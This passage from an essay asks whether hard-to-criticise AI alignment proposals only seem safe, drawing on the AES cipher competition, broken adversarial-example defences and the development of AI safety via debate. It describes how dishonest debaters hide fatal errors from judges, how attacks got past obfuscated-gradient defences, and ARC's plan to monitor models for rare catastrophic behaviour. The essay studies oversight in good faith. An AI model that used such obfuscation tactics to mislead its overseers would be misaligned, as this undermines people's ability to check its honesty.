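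The escape argument also fails if readers take the detection rate into account. A reader who knows that d is 0.9 for clear proposals and 0.2 for obscure ones will prefer an unbroken clear proposal to an unbroken obscure one, even if most unbroken proposals are obscure. But d is hard to estimate. Critics who find a counterexample usually publish it, while those who give up partway through usually leave no record, so a proposal that ten people have studied can look the same as one that nobody has read.

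### Choosing among five unbroken ciphers

Cryptographers have had to make this kind of judgement in public, and attackers have since had two decades to check it. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for an Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a new way to encrypt sensitive but unclassified government information. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) explains how NIST chose the algorithm.

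NIST wanted a block cipher, an algorithm that uses a secret key to scramble a fixed-size block of data. It reviewed 15 candidates, and in August 1999 it picked five finalists and invited anyone to attack them until 15 May 2000. Nobody reported an attack on any of the five, so NIST had to choose between unbroken proposals. Its team admitted that judging their security was "largely guesswork, as in the case of any unbroken cryptosystem".

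The team did have partial results. Each finalist repeats a set of operations, called a round, and attackers had broken versions with fewer rounds. The more rounds a cipher has beyond the largest number anyone has broken, the larger its security margin. This margin is a rough measure of safety, because a cipher could be secure with ten rounds even if it is insecure with nine. A larger margin still helps, because attacks tend to improve, and cryptographers usually build a new attack by extending an old one to more rounds.

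| Finalist | Public comments on its structure | Rounds that attackers had broken | NIST's view of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | Complicated | 5 or 11 of 16 main rounds, depending on whether the attack includes the outer layers | High |
| RC6 | Simple | 12 to 15 of 20 | Adequate |
| Rijndael | Fairly simple | 6 to 7 of 10, 7 of 12, or 7 to 9 of 14, depending on key size | Adequate |
| Serpent | Simple | 6 to 9 of 32 | High |
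| Twofish | Complicated | 6 of 16 | High |

Both complicated ciphers scored a high margin, while two of the three simple ones scored only an adequate one. NIST's team warned that any measure of this kind will be "biased against algorithms that attract greater scrutiny" during a limited period of analysis, and that an algorithm might attract more scrutiny because it is simpler to analyse, or looks simpler. They added that a cipher descended from older designs is at a similar disadvantage because attackers can start from existing attacks, whereas novel techniques benefit because attackers have had less time to find their weaknesses. The team was applying the central step of the escape argument to its own figures.

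Twofish may have scored better than Rijndael partly because few people were trying to break it. NIST knew of no outsider who had attacked Twofish simply by reducing the number of rounds. The attacks that counted towards its margin came from its own designers, who had also reported an attack on nine rounds and then explained why it didn't work. Rijndael's designers had published an attack on six of its rounds too, but other cryptographers extended it to seven, eight and, in one special setting, nine.

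Serpent doesn't fit this explanation. It was simple and outside attackers worked on it, but they got no further than 9 of its 32 rounds. Its designers had added many more rounds than they needed to resist the attacks of the time. A builder with a clear design can thus get a large safety margin openly, although more rounds make encryption slower.

### Simplicity in the competition

According to the report, the effect of simplicity on security is hard to assess, but the analysis of simple ciphers may have been easier to trust during the short review period.

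The competitors also disagreed about which ciphers were simple. Several commenters called MARS complicated, and its designers replied that in one set of programs it took fewer lines of code than Rijndael, Twofish or Serpent. RC6 was considered the simplest, but it relies on a multiplication step that is arguably much more complicated than the usual operations in a cipher. The MARS team also pointed out that cryptographers took three years to notice an error in a published analysis of RC5, the predecessor of RC6, so RC5's short description had not made the analysis easy to check.

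Checkability was easier to assess than simplicity. Rijndael and Serpent combine the key with the data using a single operation, so an analyst can trace fairly cleanly how a difference between two inputs passes through the cipher. The other three combine them in several ways, so the analyst has to rely on more estimates. Cryptographers can also build small versions of RC6 and Rijndael and experiment on them. One critic claimed that the lack of small versions of MARS severely hampered analysis, and NIST's team found this plausible.

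The MARS team conjectured that the variety of operations in its complicated cipher might protect it against attacks that nobody had yet invented. The Twofish team, whose cipher was also complicated, made a similar argument for its lookup tables, which change with the key. In the formula's terms, both teams were claiming a higher p for their designs, which could outweigh a lower d if they were right.

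One critic of Rijndael had the opposite worry, that its regularity would one day help an attacker. Like most of the finalists, Rijndael uses a table to replace each small piece of data with another, but its entire table follows from a formula with only nine terms, far fewer than you would expect for a random table. The formula for several rounds is much longer, and nobody had worked out in detail how fast it grows. The critic argued that if the formula for five rounds had only a million terms, someone with two million matching pairs of unencrypted and encrypted blocks could attack the cipher by solving a large system of linear equations. NIST gave observations like these little weight, because what they imply for security is mostly a matter of opinion.

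NIST chose Rijndael. It is hard to say how much its simplicity mattered, since Rijndael also did well on other tests and, along with Serpent, had the best speed and efficiency in hardware. *And the Winner Is!*, a textbook account of the result, quotes Susan Landau's 2004 remark that some observers thought MARS and Twofish lost partly because they were "simply too difficult to analyze fully".

The specialists had not held complexity against those two ciphers at first. At a conference in March 1999, attendees gave each of the 15 candidates a yes, a no or a question mark. According to *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard*, a history of the competition, RC6 received 79 yes votes, Rijndael 77, Twofish 64, MARS 58 and Serpent 52. Twofish and MARS, the two complicated ciphers, finished ahead of Serpent, one of the simple ones.

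NIST's team judged the ciphers much as a reader who takes d into account would. They looked at how many rounds had been broken, noted which ciphers had been hard to study in the time available, and declined to reduce everything to a score. They could do this because the attacks, the comments and the attackers' names were all public.

### Twenty years of attacks on the winner

After NIST made Rijndael the standard, it became a far more attractive target. Nearly every modern 64-bit processor now has built-in instructions for it, and almost all web browsers use protocols that rely on it. *Review of the Advanced Encryption Standard* (Mouha, 2021) collects the most significant published attacks. The table below compares the most rounds that attackers had broken by 2000 and by 2021. It leaves out attacks that only slightly improve on trying every key, and attacks that need data encrypted under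 several related keys.

| Key size | Rounds in the full cipher | Broken by 2000 | Broken by 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 bits | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 192 bits | 12 | 7 | 9 |
| 256 bits | 14 | 8 | 10 |

With the smallest key, two decades of work have not extended the best attacks beyond seven rounds, though a seven-round attack now needs much less data. With the larger keys, attacks now reach two more rounds, but the full cipher still has several more than attackers can break.

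Two kinds of attack that the table leaves out do apply to the full cipher. One is the biclique attack, which tries every key but skips some rounds of the calculation for each. The fastest one in Mouha's list takes the equivalent of about 2¹²⁶ encryptions against a 128-bit key, which has 2¹²⁸ possible values. That is about four times faster than trying every key in full, but still impossible in practice.

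The related-key attacks are more surprising. In these, the attacker sees data encrypted under several secret keys and knows, or even chooses, how the keys are mathematically related. One such attack on the full cipher with 256-bit keys takes about 2⁹⁹·⁵ steps (roughly 10³⁰), which is too many to carry out in practice but vastly fewer than the 2²⁵⁶ possible keys.

Whether such a result breaks the cipher depends on the reviewer's standard. Mouha counts both kinds of attack as weaknesses because they don't work on every cipher with the same key and block sizes. A reviewer who rejected every cipher with such a weakness would have rejected AES. That would probably have been a false break if the standard is whether the cipher keeps data secret in normal use. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) remained the official text until May 2023, when NIST replaced it with an update that made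 no technical change to the algorithm.

That the cipher was still unbroken in ordinary use in 2021 is much stronger evidence of its soundness than that it was unbroken in 2000. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a cautious observer in 2000 gave Rijndael a 50% chance of being sound before considering the review it had received. If that review had a 50% chance of exposing a serious flaw if there was one, the observer should have raised the estimate to 67%. If twenty more years of attacks raised the chance of exposing such a flaw to 95%, the observer should now be about 95% confident that the cipher is sound.

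The history can't show whether the designers of the complicated ciphers were wrong. MARS and Twofish may be just as secure, or may contain flaws that nobody has had much reason to look for since they lost. Choosing a proposal attracts critics to it, so its flaws become more likely to be found, while the chance of finding flaws in the losers stays roughly the same. This matters for the escape argument because adopting an obscure proposal may eventually expose its flaws. People might have time to replace a flawed cipher, but they might not have time to replace a flawed alignment proposal for a very capable AI.

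### Image classifiers that were hard to attack

In the second case, critics found flaws that an earlier round of review had missed. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns labels to pictures. Changes too slight for people to notice can often make it mislabel a picture, and researchers call the changed picture an adversarial example. By 2018 many groups had proposed defences and tested them against the standard attack.

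The standard attack uses the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error would change with a tiny change to each pixel. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. The total change must stay within a limit, often 8 levels out of 256 for each colour value.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, noticed that a defence can resist this attack without making the classifier any harder to fool. It only has to make the gradient useless. The pictures that fool the classifier still exist, but the usual way of searching for them no longer finds them. Athalye and his colleagues called this effect "obfuscated gradients", and described three ways to cause it:

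- A defence may include a step that has no usable gradient, such as rounding.
- It may change the picture or the network at random each time, so that the gradient from one run is misleading in the next.
- It may pass the picture through so many stages of calculation that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control.

They then examined the defences in papers accepted by the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine learning conference. They included every defence whose builders claimed it would withstand an attacker with full access to the network, except two that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the remaining nine relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially.

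One of the seven, thermometer encoding, shows how this worked. It replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. With ten marks, a value of 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the colour usually leaves the row the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the picture. Athalye and his colleagues ran the picture through the real encoding, but treated the encoding as a smooth ramp when calculating the gradient. This gradient was slightly wrong, but it was good enough over many steps.

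They averaged the gradient over many random runs for defences that use randomness. One defence cleans up the picture first, and there they left the cleaning in place but ignored it when calculating the gradient, since a cleaned picture is nearly the same as the original. The table gives the share of attacked pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly, for the defences where the study gives both figures. The rows use different sets of pictures and limits, so figures are comparable only within a row.

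| Defence | Accuracy its builders reported | Accuracy in the 2018 study |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Cropping, compressing or rebuilding the picture | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the picture towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

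The attack partly succeeded against Defense-GAN, a defence similar to PixelDefend, leaving the classifier with 55% accuracy. In theory the attack should have reduced accuracy to zero, but it fell short because the defence cleans up pictures imperfectly. The remaining accuracy is therefore apparently not a sign that the idea behind the defence was sound.

The two defences that held up both used adversarial training, which Athalye and his colleagues describe as conceptually simple. Developers search for the small change to a picture, within a set limit, that most increases the classifier's error, train the classifier to label the changed picture correctly, and repeat. The plain version kept 47% accuracy when tested on the same pictures and under the same limit as thermometer encoding.

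A reader comparing the published figures in early 2018 would have preferred thermometer encoding plus adversarial training, which had 80% accuracy under attack. A better attack reduced this to 30%, which was worse than adversarial training alone. Because the encoding was hard to analyse, it misled its designers as well as the reviewers. The designers had trained the network against their own attack on encoded images, which was comparatively weak, so the network never learned to resist a stronger one.

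Other builders didn't worry about attacks that seemed too difficult to carry out. The group behind random resizing and padding tested attacks on a few fixed random patterns and dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and his colleagues carried out that attack, and it succeeded every time. PixelDefend's builders had set aside an attack on their whole system because it would take a lot of computation and the gradient was hard to calculate.

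Athalye and his colleagues point out that if two defences are equally robust, but one takes a second to attack and the other takes ten, the extra time doesn't make the second more robust. Similarly, an alignment proposal that takes critics sixty hours to review is no safer than an equally flawed one that takes three. The extra work may even help an alignment proposal less than it helps a password system or a cipher, where it might at least deter an attacker, because an AI that does what its training made it do isn't deterred by how long the proposal takes to review.

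The study supports the part of the escape argument about checkability, but provides little evidence about vague or very long proposals. The builders had not written vaguely. Four of the nine groups had released their complete source code, and three of those four groups' defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Reviewers could know exactly what a defence did and still fail to check it with their usual tool.

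The figures also don't show what share of bad defences the standard attack catches. All nine defences had survived their builders' own tests, and only two (22%) kept their claims under the new ones. But nobody knows how many other defences the standard attack had eliminated before their builders submitted a paper. If it had eliminated hundreds, it was a good test that let a few bad defences through.

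Obscurity didn't protect these defences for long. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the study appeared at another conference only three months after ICLR. The defences were new, prominent and backed by definite numbers, so critics had good reason to attack them. Researchers have since found ways past later defences too. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), for example, presents ways past systems meant to detect adversarial examples.

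Athalye and his colleagues also list signs that an attack failed because it was weak rather than because the defense was strong. If the attacker may change a picture without limit, every classifier should fail, so an attack that doesn't always succeed under those conditions is a bad one. Random guessing shouldn't find adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses, and many small steps should do at least as well as one large step. An attacker who knows everything about the network should do at least as well as one who doesn't.

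Thermometer encoding failed that last check before anyone invented the new attack. In its developers' own tests, a network using the encoding with adversarial training kept 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access to it, but only 67% against adversarial images made using a different network.

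## Whether criticism leads to better proposals

The neglect argument assumes that proposals improve mainly when critics show the builders what to fix. If so, a clear proposal that critics have broken should improve over time, while one that nobody examines should change little.

AI safety via debate is a good proposal for tracing what happens after criticism. Its creators described it clearly in 2018, researchers reported a serious flaw in 2020, and other researchers published repairs in 2023, 2025 and 2026. It is also a favourable case for the neglect argument, because a proposal that everyone had abandoned would have no repairs to trace.

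### The 2018 proposal

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge decides which one said the most true and useful things, and each agent learns to maximise its chance of winning.

The debate proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In one example, two agents advise a judge on where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because each agent has a reason to raise the best objection available.

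Debate can also settle questions that are far too big for the judge. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to about a million (2²⁰) and how many are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half must also be wrong. Bob picks that half, Alice splits it again, and after 20 splits they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and his co-authors proved that perfect play in such a game can answer any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

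The proof assumes that both agents can compute anything, so Bob always knows which half is wrong. Irving and his co-authors offered it only as an analogy, and said experiments are needed to find out whether lying is harder in practice than refuting a lie.

### An error that neither debater can find

Researchers then had people play the game. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on these experiments, lists several ways that dishonest debaters got an advantage and the rules the researchers added in response.

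| What the dishonest debater did | The added rule |
|---|---|
| Avoided precise answers and steered away from weak points | Each side states a set of claims, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Made true claims that were misleading together | Debaters can argue about which answer the claims support |
| Used an ambiguous word and chose its meaning later | The opponent can question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate went on |
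| Kept returning to the same question | Debaters pay part of their score to choose where the debate goes next |
| Overstated their confidence | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities, not for winning |

Without the last rule, a debater who claims 99.99% certainty would beat one who correctly claims 98%, and would do so 98% of the time. In *Writeup*, an earlier progress report, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues credit a conversation with Chelsea Voss, who was outside the main group, for inspiring the rule about questioning a saved copy. So far the history fits the neglect argument well, since people could see exactly how each rule failed and what to change.

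The next, harder problem was that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number known to be a product of smaller primes that nobody has found. The honest debater says the number has smaller prime factors, because a reliable test shows that it isn't prime, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but a debater who could always tell which one could find the factors, which nobody can do.

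The dishonest debater can likewise say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge now sees two long arguments, and each debater says the other's contains a hidden error. Any step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, and so is almost any step they check in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would cause trouble, because a judge might see that proving a test correct is much easier than factoring a huge number. They worried more about their physics questions because, as far as they could tell, they could build a similar argument for every one of them. The dishonest debater chooses a subclaim that is probably true if the dishonest answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong, argues that the subclaim supports the answer, and then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many rounds, either the dishonest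 debater is defending something true or the judge has accepted many false assumptions.

If such an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding it. A judge who could check all 1,000 wouldn't need a debate. The dishonest debater has the same advantage as the builder of an obscure proposal in the escape argument, because even critics who are sure there is a flaw can't win without finding it.

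Irving and others had raised the general problem on theoretical grounds several years earlier. The experiments showed that people could create it often, in ordinary language, and in a form that was hard to tell from honest argument. Barnes and Christiano had no fix and concluded that debate might only be trustworthy for arguments that are small or that stay correct unless they contain many flaws.

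### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In their protocol, the honest debater does little more work than solving the problem would take, and the human judge answers only a small, fixed number of questions. The honest debater still wins against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power.

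The protocol works because Alice writes out her argument in steps that people could check if they had enough time. Bob only has to point to a wrong step, with no hidden structure to search. If the AI has drafted a legal contract, for example, a person needs to read only a few sentences of it, however long it is.

Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also designed a version of debate that allows for human judgements that vary from one occasion to the next. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a study of this version, describes how it works. At each step, Alice states the probability of a particular result. Bob either accepts her figure or stops the debate to challenge it, in which case the judge settles that one dispute. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors checked their main theorem for variable judgements with Lean, a program that mechanically verifies every step of a proof.

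With the repair, if Alice has written a large program, she must also document how and why every part of it works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism. The 2018 game let the debaters skip nearly all of that documentation and focus on the disputed part.

### Making the liar find the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) again narrows the debate to one subclaim at a time, but changes who has to find the error. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether she thinks Bob's probability is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim, and in the last round a person judges the answer directly. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she was right about its direction. She can also earn points if his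 probabilities for the subclaims are inconsistent with the one he gave for the claim they support.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably choose a true one, so Bob's estimate for it is wrong by only 10 percentage points. If she hides an error this way again in the next round, he is wrong by about 1 point. She gains very little because she can't find the flaw either, which would have helped her win in the old game.

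The guarantee needs two main assumptions. One is that an honest Alice can correctly answer every subclaim she might have to defend. The other is stability, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely overturn the conclusion. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose a drug is effective if most published studies say so, and two thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of those that support the drug. This gives ρ = 4, however many studies there are. For an argument in which every one of 100 steps has to hold, ρ is 100.

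Alice can therefore lose even when she is right. If she can support the right answer only with a long chain of steps that each have to hold, Bob can defeat her by assigning slightly too low a probability to many of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish a true argument of this kind from a false one, and they would rather reject both. They point out that stability affects only how useful the protocol is, because an honest Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice without it.

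The guarantee also applies on average over many questions, so the judge may be wrong about some. It lets Bob use much more computation than Alice, by a factor that includes 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. That part of the factor is 4,096 with four subclaims and over a billion with ten, so Alice can use only a few subclaims at a time.

### Repairing the repair

The 2025 paper originally had three authors, and its main theorem contained an error. According to a footnote in the July 2026 revision, the error was in the definition of stability, which used conditional probabilities (how likely a subclaim is to be true given the others). The corrected definition uses marginal probabilities (how likely each subclaim is to be true on its own). Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and became co-authors.

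One of the researchers behind the 2020 experiments had already raised a different objection in an online discussion. They were impressed by the mathematics but thought the protocol didn't solve the original examples. In their view, the difficulty had always been telling honest complicated arguments from dishonest ones, and a judge could stay safe by rejecting anything that might be obfuscated. They also found the paper's title a bit misleading.

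In October 2026, the three people who had corrected the theorem published a simpler protocol with one of the theorem's original authors. In Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob checks how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her answers. If it is more sensitive than an agreed limit, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

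In one example, Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because two thirds of the published papers support it. If most papers actually oppose it, at least a quarter of those she listed must not support it, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim. If Alice instead says that 50 out of 99 papers support it, a single mistake could reverse the majority and Bob would have to check all 50, but he can win by pointing this out.

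The chance of catching a lie shrinks with every level of the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it is at least 1 in 1,024 (4⁵), so about 3,000 debates would be enough to catch a lie 95% of the time. Checking the whole argument, with 99 subclaims at each level, would require about 9.5 billion judgements.

The new protocol covers the same problems as the 2025 one but gives a stronger guarantee, which holds for each question, not just on average. Bob can also follow the same strategy whatever Alice does, whereas his winning strategy in the 2025 version depends on hers. This should make training more stable. The problem the forum commenter described remains, because a true argument that is too sensitive still loses.

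### Did the repairs make debate harder to review?

| Version | What Alice has to provide | Which arguments the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | One short statement at a time | Nearly any, if both agents have unlimited computing power |
| 2023 | The complete argument, written out | Those that people could check step by step |
| 2025 | Subclaims, and a guess at Bob's error | Stable ones, on average over many questions |
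| 2026 | Subclaims and their answers | Stable ones, on every question |

For several years the repairs made the protocols more complicated. The 2018 game has five steps, while the 2025 protocol has five steps before the debate begins and eight in each round. The proofs also got harder. The 2018 theorem follows in two sentences from a textbook result. In the 2025 proof, Bob's probabilities come from a procedure that repeatedly adjusts them wherever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody can run this procedure, because it needs the true answers, but the proof only has to show that the resulting strategy exists and isn't too large.

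As debate became more formal, fewer people could find its flaws. Anyone who played the 2018 game for long enough might have discovered the problem of hidden errors, but only someone comfortable with formal proofs could have noticed the wrong definition of stability, which the three original authors had missed. Critics tend to leave such formal schemes alone, although debate was already famous enough to attract the specialists it needed.

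The 2026 protocol reverses the trend. Each round has three steps, and the proof relies mainly on a standard result about optimisation. Li and colleagues describe the protocol as simpler to execute and analyse than the earlier version. They could simplify it because they recognised that stability was equivalent to a quantity mathematicians had already studied under another name. They needed the complicated version to see this, so its extra complexity seems to have been a temporary stage in the work.

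The repairs also defined the limits of debate more precisely. In 2018, a critic who doubted that honesty wins would have had to argue about human nature and AI training in general. Now the critic can ask whether arguments about a topic such as the safety of a new AI system are stable, and how anyone would know.

Some of the remaining questions don't need advanced mathematics. All the guarantees assume that human judgement gives correct answers to simple questions, and the 2025 paper lists systematic human error as an open problem. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to stop an AI from sabotaging research. The AI must have become good at debate, good debating must imply that it is mostly honest, it must stay honest in use, and the setting must tolerate some errors. The theorems mainly support the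 second condition, so a critic can challenge the other three without following the proofs.

### ARC after the contest

Almost every proposal in ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge was refuted, so the contest is a natural place to check whether criticism led to better ones. In a 2026 essay, a researcher at ARC, who wasn't speaking for the whole group, described a programme that has moved far from training an honest reporter. Developers would watch an AI during training and record structure as it forms inside the model. They would use this record to estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic, then train the model to reduce that estimate.

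ARC aims to detect failures too rare to show up in testing. If a model behaves catastrophically on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has about a 0.1% chance of including such an input. ARC therefore wants estimates that never assume unseen cases resemble seen ones. It calls these estimates mechanistic.

The researcher illustrates this with whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers score +1, so the 1,000 scores add up to 40. Ordinary sampling would estimate the average as 40 ÷ 1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the presumption that the scores balance out and that one number's score is no evidence about another's. The remaining numbers are therefore still presumed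 to average zero, and the estimate is 40 ÷ 2³⁰, which is almost exactly zero. If the presumption is wrong, there should be some structural reason that a better estimate can take into account.

ARC's central conjecture, the Matching Sampling Principle, is that for any type of network there is a mechanistic estimate at least as good as sampling, on average over random networks of that type. For one simple type, ARC has a method that matches the accuracy of sampling with less computation. Outsiders can easily review this part of the programme by running both methods and comparing them, and the researcher says ARC can give different types of network to different academics.

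A breaker's story about an improbable world also still shapes the researcher's design, much as the story of the scrambled simulator ruled out some contest entries. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody could learn more from reading it than from running it. If an AI's workings were scrambled this way, inspecting the finished model would be hopeless. The researcher gives this as the reason for watching the model during training.

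It is harder to say whether criticism of the contest entries led to the new programme. The researcher traces the main idea to older work on heuristic estimates and doesn't describe it as a repair of any entry. ARC seems to have changed the problem more than it fixed a proposal.

The other parts of the programme are much less developed, as the researcher acknowledges. There is no clear definition of "mechanistic". The group has no non-trivial example of recording a model's structure that it fully understands, and the researcher writes that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". Deciding what the AI should be aligned to is the most neglected part. Another part would detect answers that look good for the wrong reasons, which is close to the original worry about a reporter that says what people want to hear. Nobody has managed to state that idea as a mathematical conjecture, so nobody can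 refute it yet. Because the researcher names these gaps, readers at least won't mistake the lack of refutations for success.

### Proposals with fewer critics

The neglect argument also predicts that unexamined proposals don't improve. Infra-Bayesianism, part of Vanessa Kosoy's research programme, might seem a good test of this. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a definite probability for everything that might happen, whereas an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of such probability assignments, and the agent plans for the worst one. This is meant to help an agent in a world too complicated for it to model exactly.

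Few people work on the programme, but mathematicians can sometimes learn from a failed proof, without a critic, that something has to change. A small mathematical programme could therefore improve steadily with little outside attention, although the mistake in the 2025 debate paper shows that authors can miss errors in their own theorems. A fair test would need a list of Kosoy's revisions and who or what prompted each one, which nobody seems to have made.

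Criticism doesn't always lead to a better proposal. The QACI plan's author accepted the paperclip objection but couldn't think of a fix that seemed likely to work.

Debate had good critics, and it also had people whose employers paid them to work on it for years. Irving co-wrote the 2018 proposal at OpenAI, the 2023 repair at Google DeepMind and the 2025 repair at the UK AI Security Institute. Christiano helped to propose debate and then helped to find its most serious flaw. QACI might have been repaired too with similar support, or its flaw might be harder to fix.

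### Demanding reviewers and influential papers

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, studied criticism on a larger scale, using 1,000 *Nature Communications* papers from each year from 2017 to 2024, with all the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies. A language model divided the correspondence into separate criticisms and scored each from 1 to 10 for severity, quality and how constructive it was. It also scored how much work the authors did in response. Jiang and colleagues then compared the scores with the citations each paper received in the three years after publication.

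Papers that received more severe criticism, better comments and heavier revision tended to be cited more. The amount of revision had the strongest association with citations, even after controls for team size and experience, the number of reviewers and rounds, and the year. Severe criticism was associated with more citations mainly when it concerned a paper's central ideas, its novelty or the interpretation of its results. How constructive the comments were had almost no association with citations. If criticism does improve papers, it may do so even when the reviewer doesn't suggest a solution.

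But Jiang and colleagues don't claim that demanding review causes influence, and their sample includes only papers that the journal eventually published. That selection could produce the association by itself, because a paper accepted despite severe criticism probably has unusual strengths, while a weaker paper that receives the same criticism is rejected. Reviewers may also work harder on ambitious papers that would have been influential anyway. And a paper can be cited often without being right.

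Critical letters that leading journals published after a paper appeared seemed to change little. Reviewers can make authors respond before publication, because authors who ignore them may not get published. Most alignment critics are like the letter writers, since a builder who posts a proposal on a forum can ignore every comment. The builders of debate responded because they wanted to, and ARC's contest offered entrants money, which gave them a reason to answer known objections.

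### Improving by experiment

Builders can also improve a technique that nobody can analyse, by trying it, measuring the result and keeping the changes that help. The 2018 debate paper included a small experiment of this kind. A classifier had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and two agents chose which pixels to reveal while arguing for different answers. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

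Later researchers tested debates between language models, and Li and colleagues regard the results as some evidence that debate helps limited judges. They also mention large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Developers used this debate-like method without first proving that honesty would win. They might still not be using it if they had waited for a theorem that covered their models.

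This weakens the claim that proposals improve *mainly* through criticism. But experiments lead to improvements only in what is measured, and experimenters usually check a method on questions whose answers they already know. In the online discussion of the 2025 protocol, one participant thought that many of the experiments since 2018 had been too weak to detect the problem of hidden errors. The 2020 experiments, which were also a form of adversarial review, found the problem because the dishonest debaters were people trying hard to win, and the researchers looked closely at how they did it.

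Criticism can also stop a line of work too early. One forum post on the state of alignment research described two imaginary researchers. One spends a few months on ELK, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. The other spends the same time on debate, produces some toy results and feels that he is making progress. The post presented the researcher who stopped more favourably.

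A commenter called this picture of ELK and debate "massively overconfident". They argued that worst-case objections to the two ideas don't rule out partial solutions, just as a problem that is intractable in general can have a fast solution for a restricted class of cases. They also said that people often give up at the first apparent hurdle. As an example of progress on debate, they cited work by Akbir Khan and colleagues, who found that debates between more persuasive language models led to more truthful answers. The commenter still wanted more people to learn to play builder and breaker, but also wanted them to test the resulting objections on real models.

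The history of debate supports the commenter on this point. In 2020 a critic could reasonably have called debate broken, and it did fail the worst-case standard. Barnes and Christiano suggested exploring other approaches, including ways to trust what a model has learned from its data without verifying each answer through debate. If everyone had abandoned debate, nobody would have found the restricted classes of arguments for which it can work.

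The commenter also said that a strong theoretical argument could rule out a whole class of solutions, but that nobody had one for ELK or debate. Another commenter doubted that anyone would ever find one in alignment. Li and colleagues have now proved a limited result of this kind. If a protocol can only ask people questions and receive their answers, the number of questions it needs grows at least in proportion to ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels in the argument. Their own protocol comes close to that minimum, so further work on the rules of debate alone can't greatly reduce the number of questions needed to check sensitive arguments.

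A better protocol would have to use something other than people's answers. In classical computer science, a checker who can read a program's code can verify far more than one who can only run it. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgement, but they leave open whether some weaker assumption about how people judge would be enough.

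## Review rules that do not reward obscurity

Debate improved because skilled people spent years on it. Most proposals won't get that much attention, but anyone who runs a contest, a fund or a forum can choose rules that make it harder for an obscure proposal to go unexamined. Every such rule has drawbacks, and people could game any of them.

### What to ask of builders

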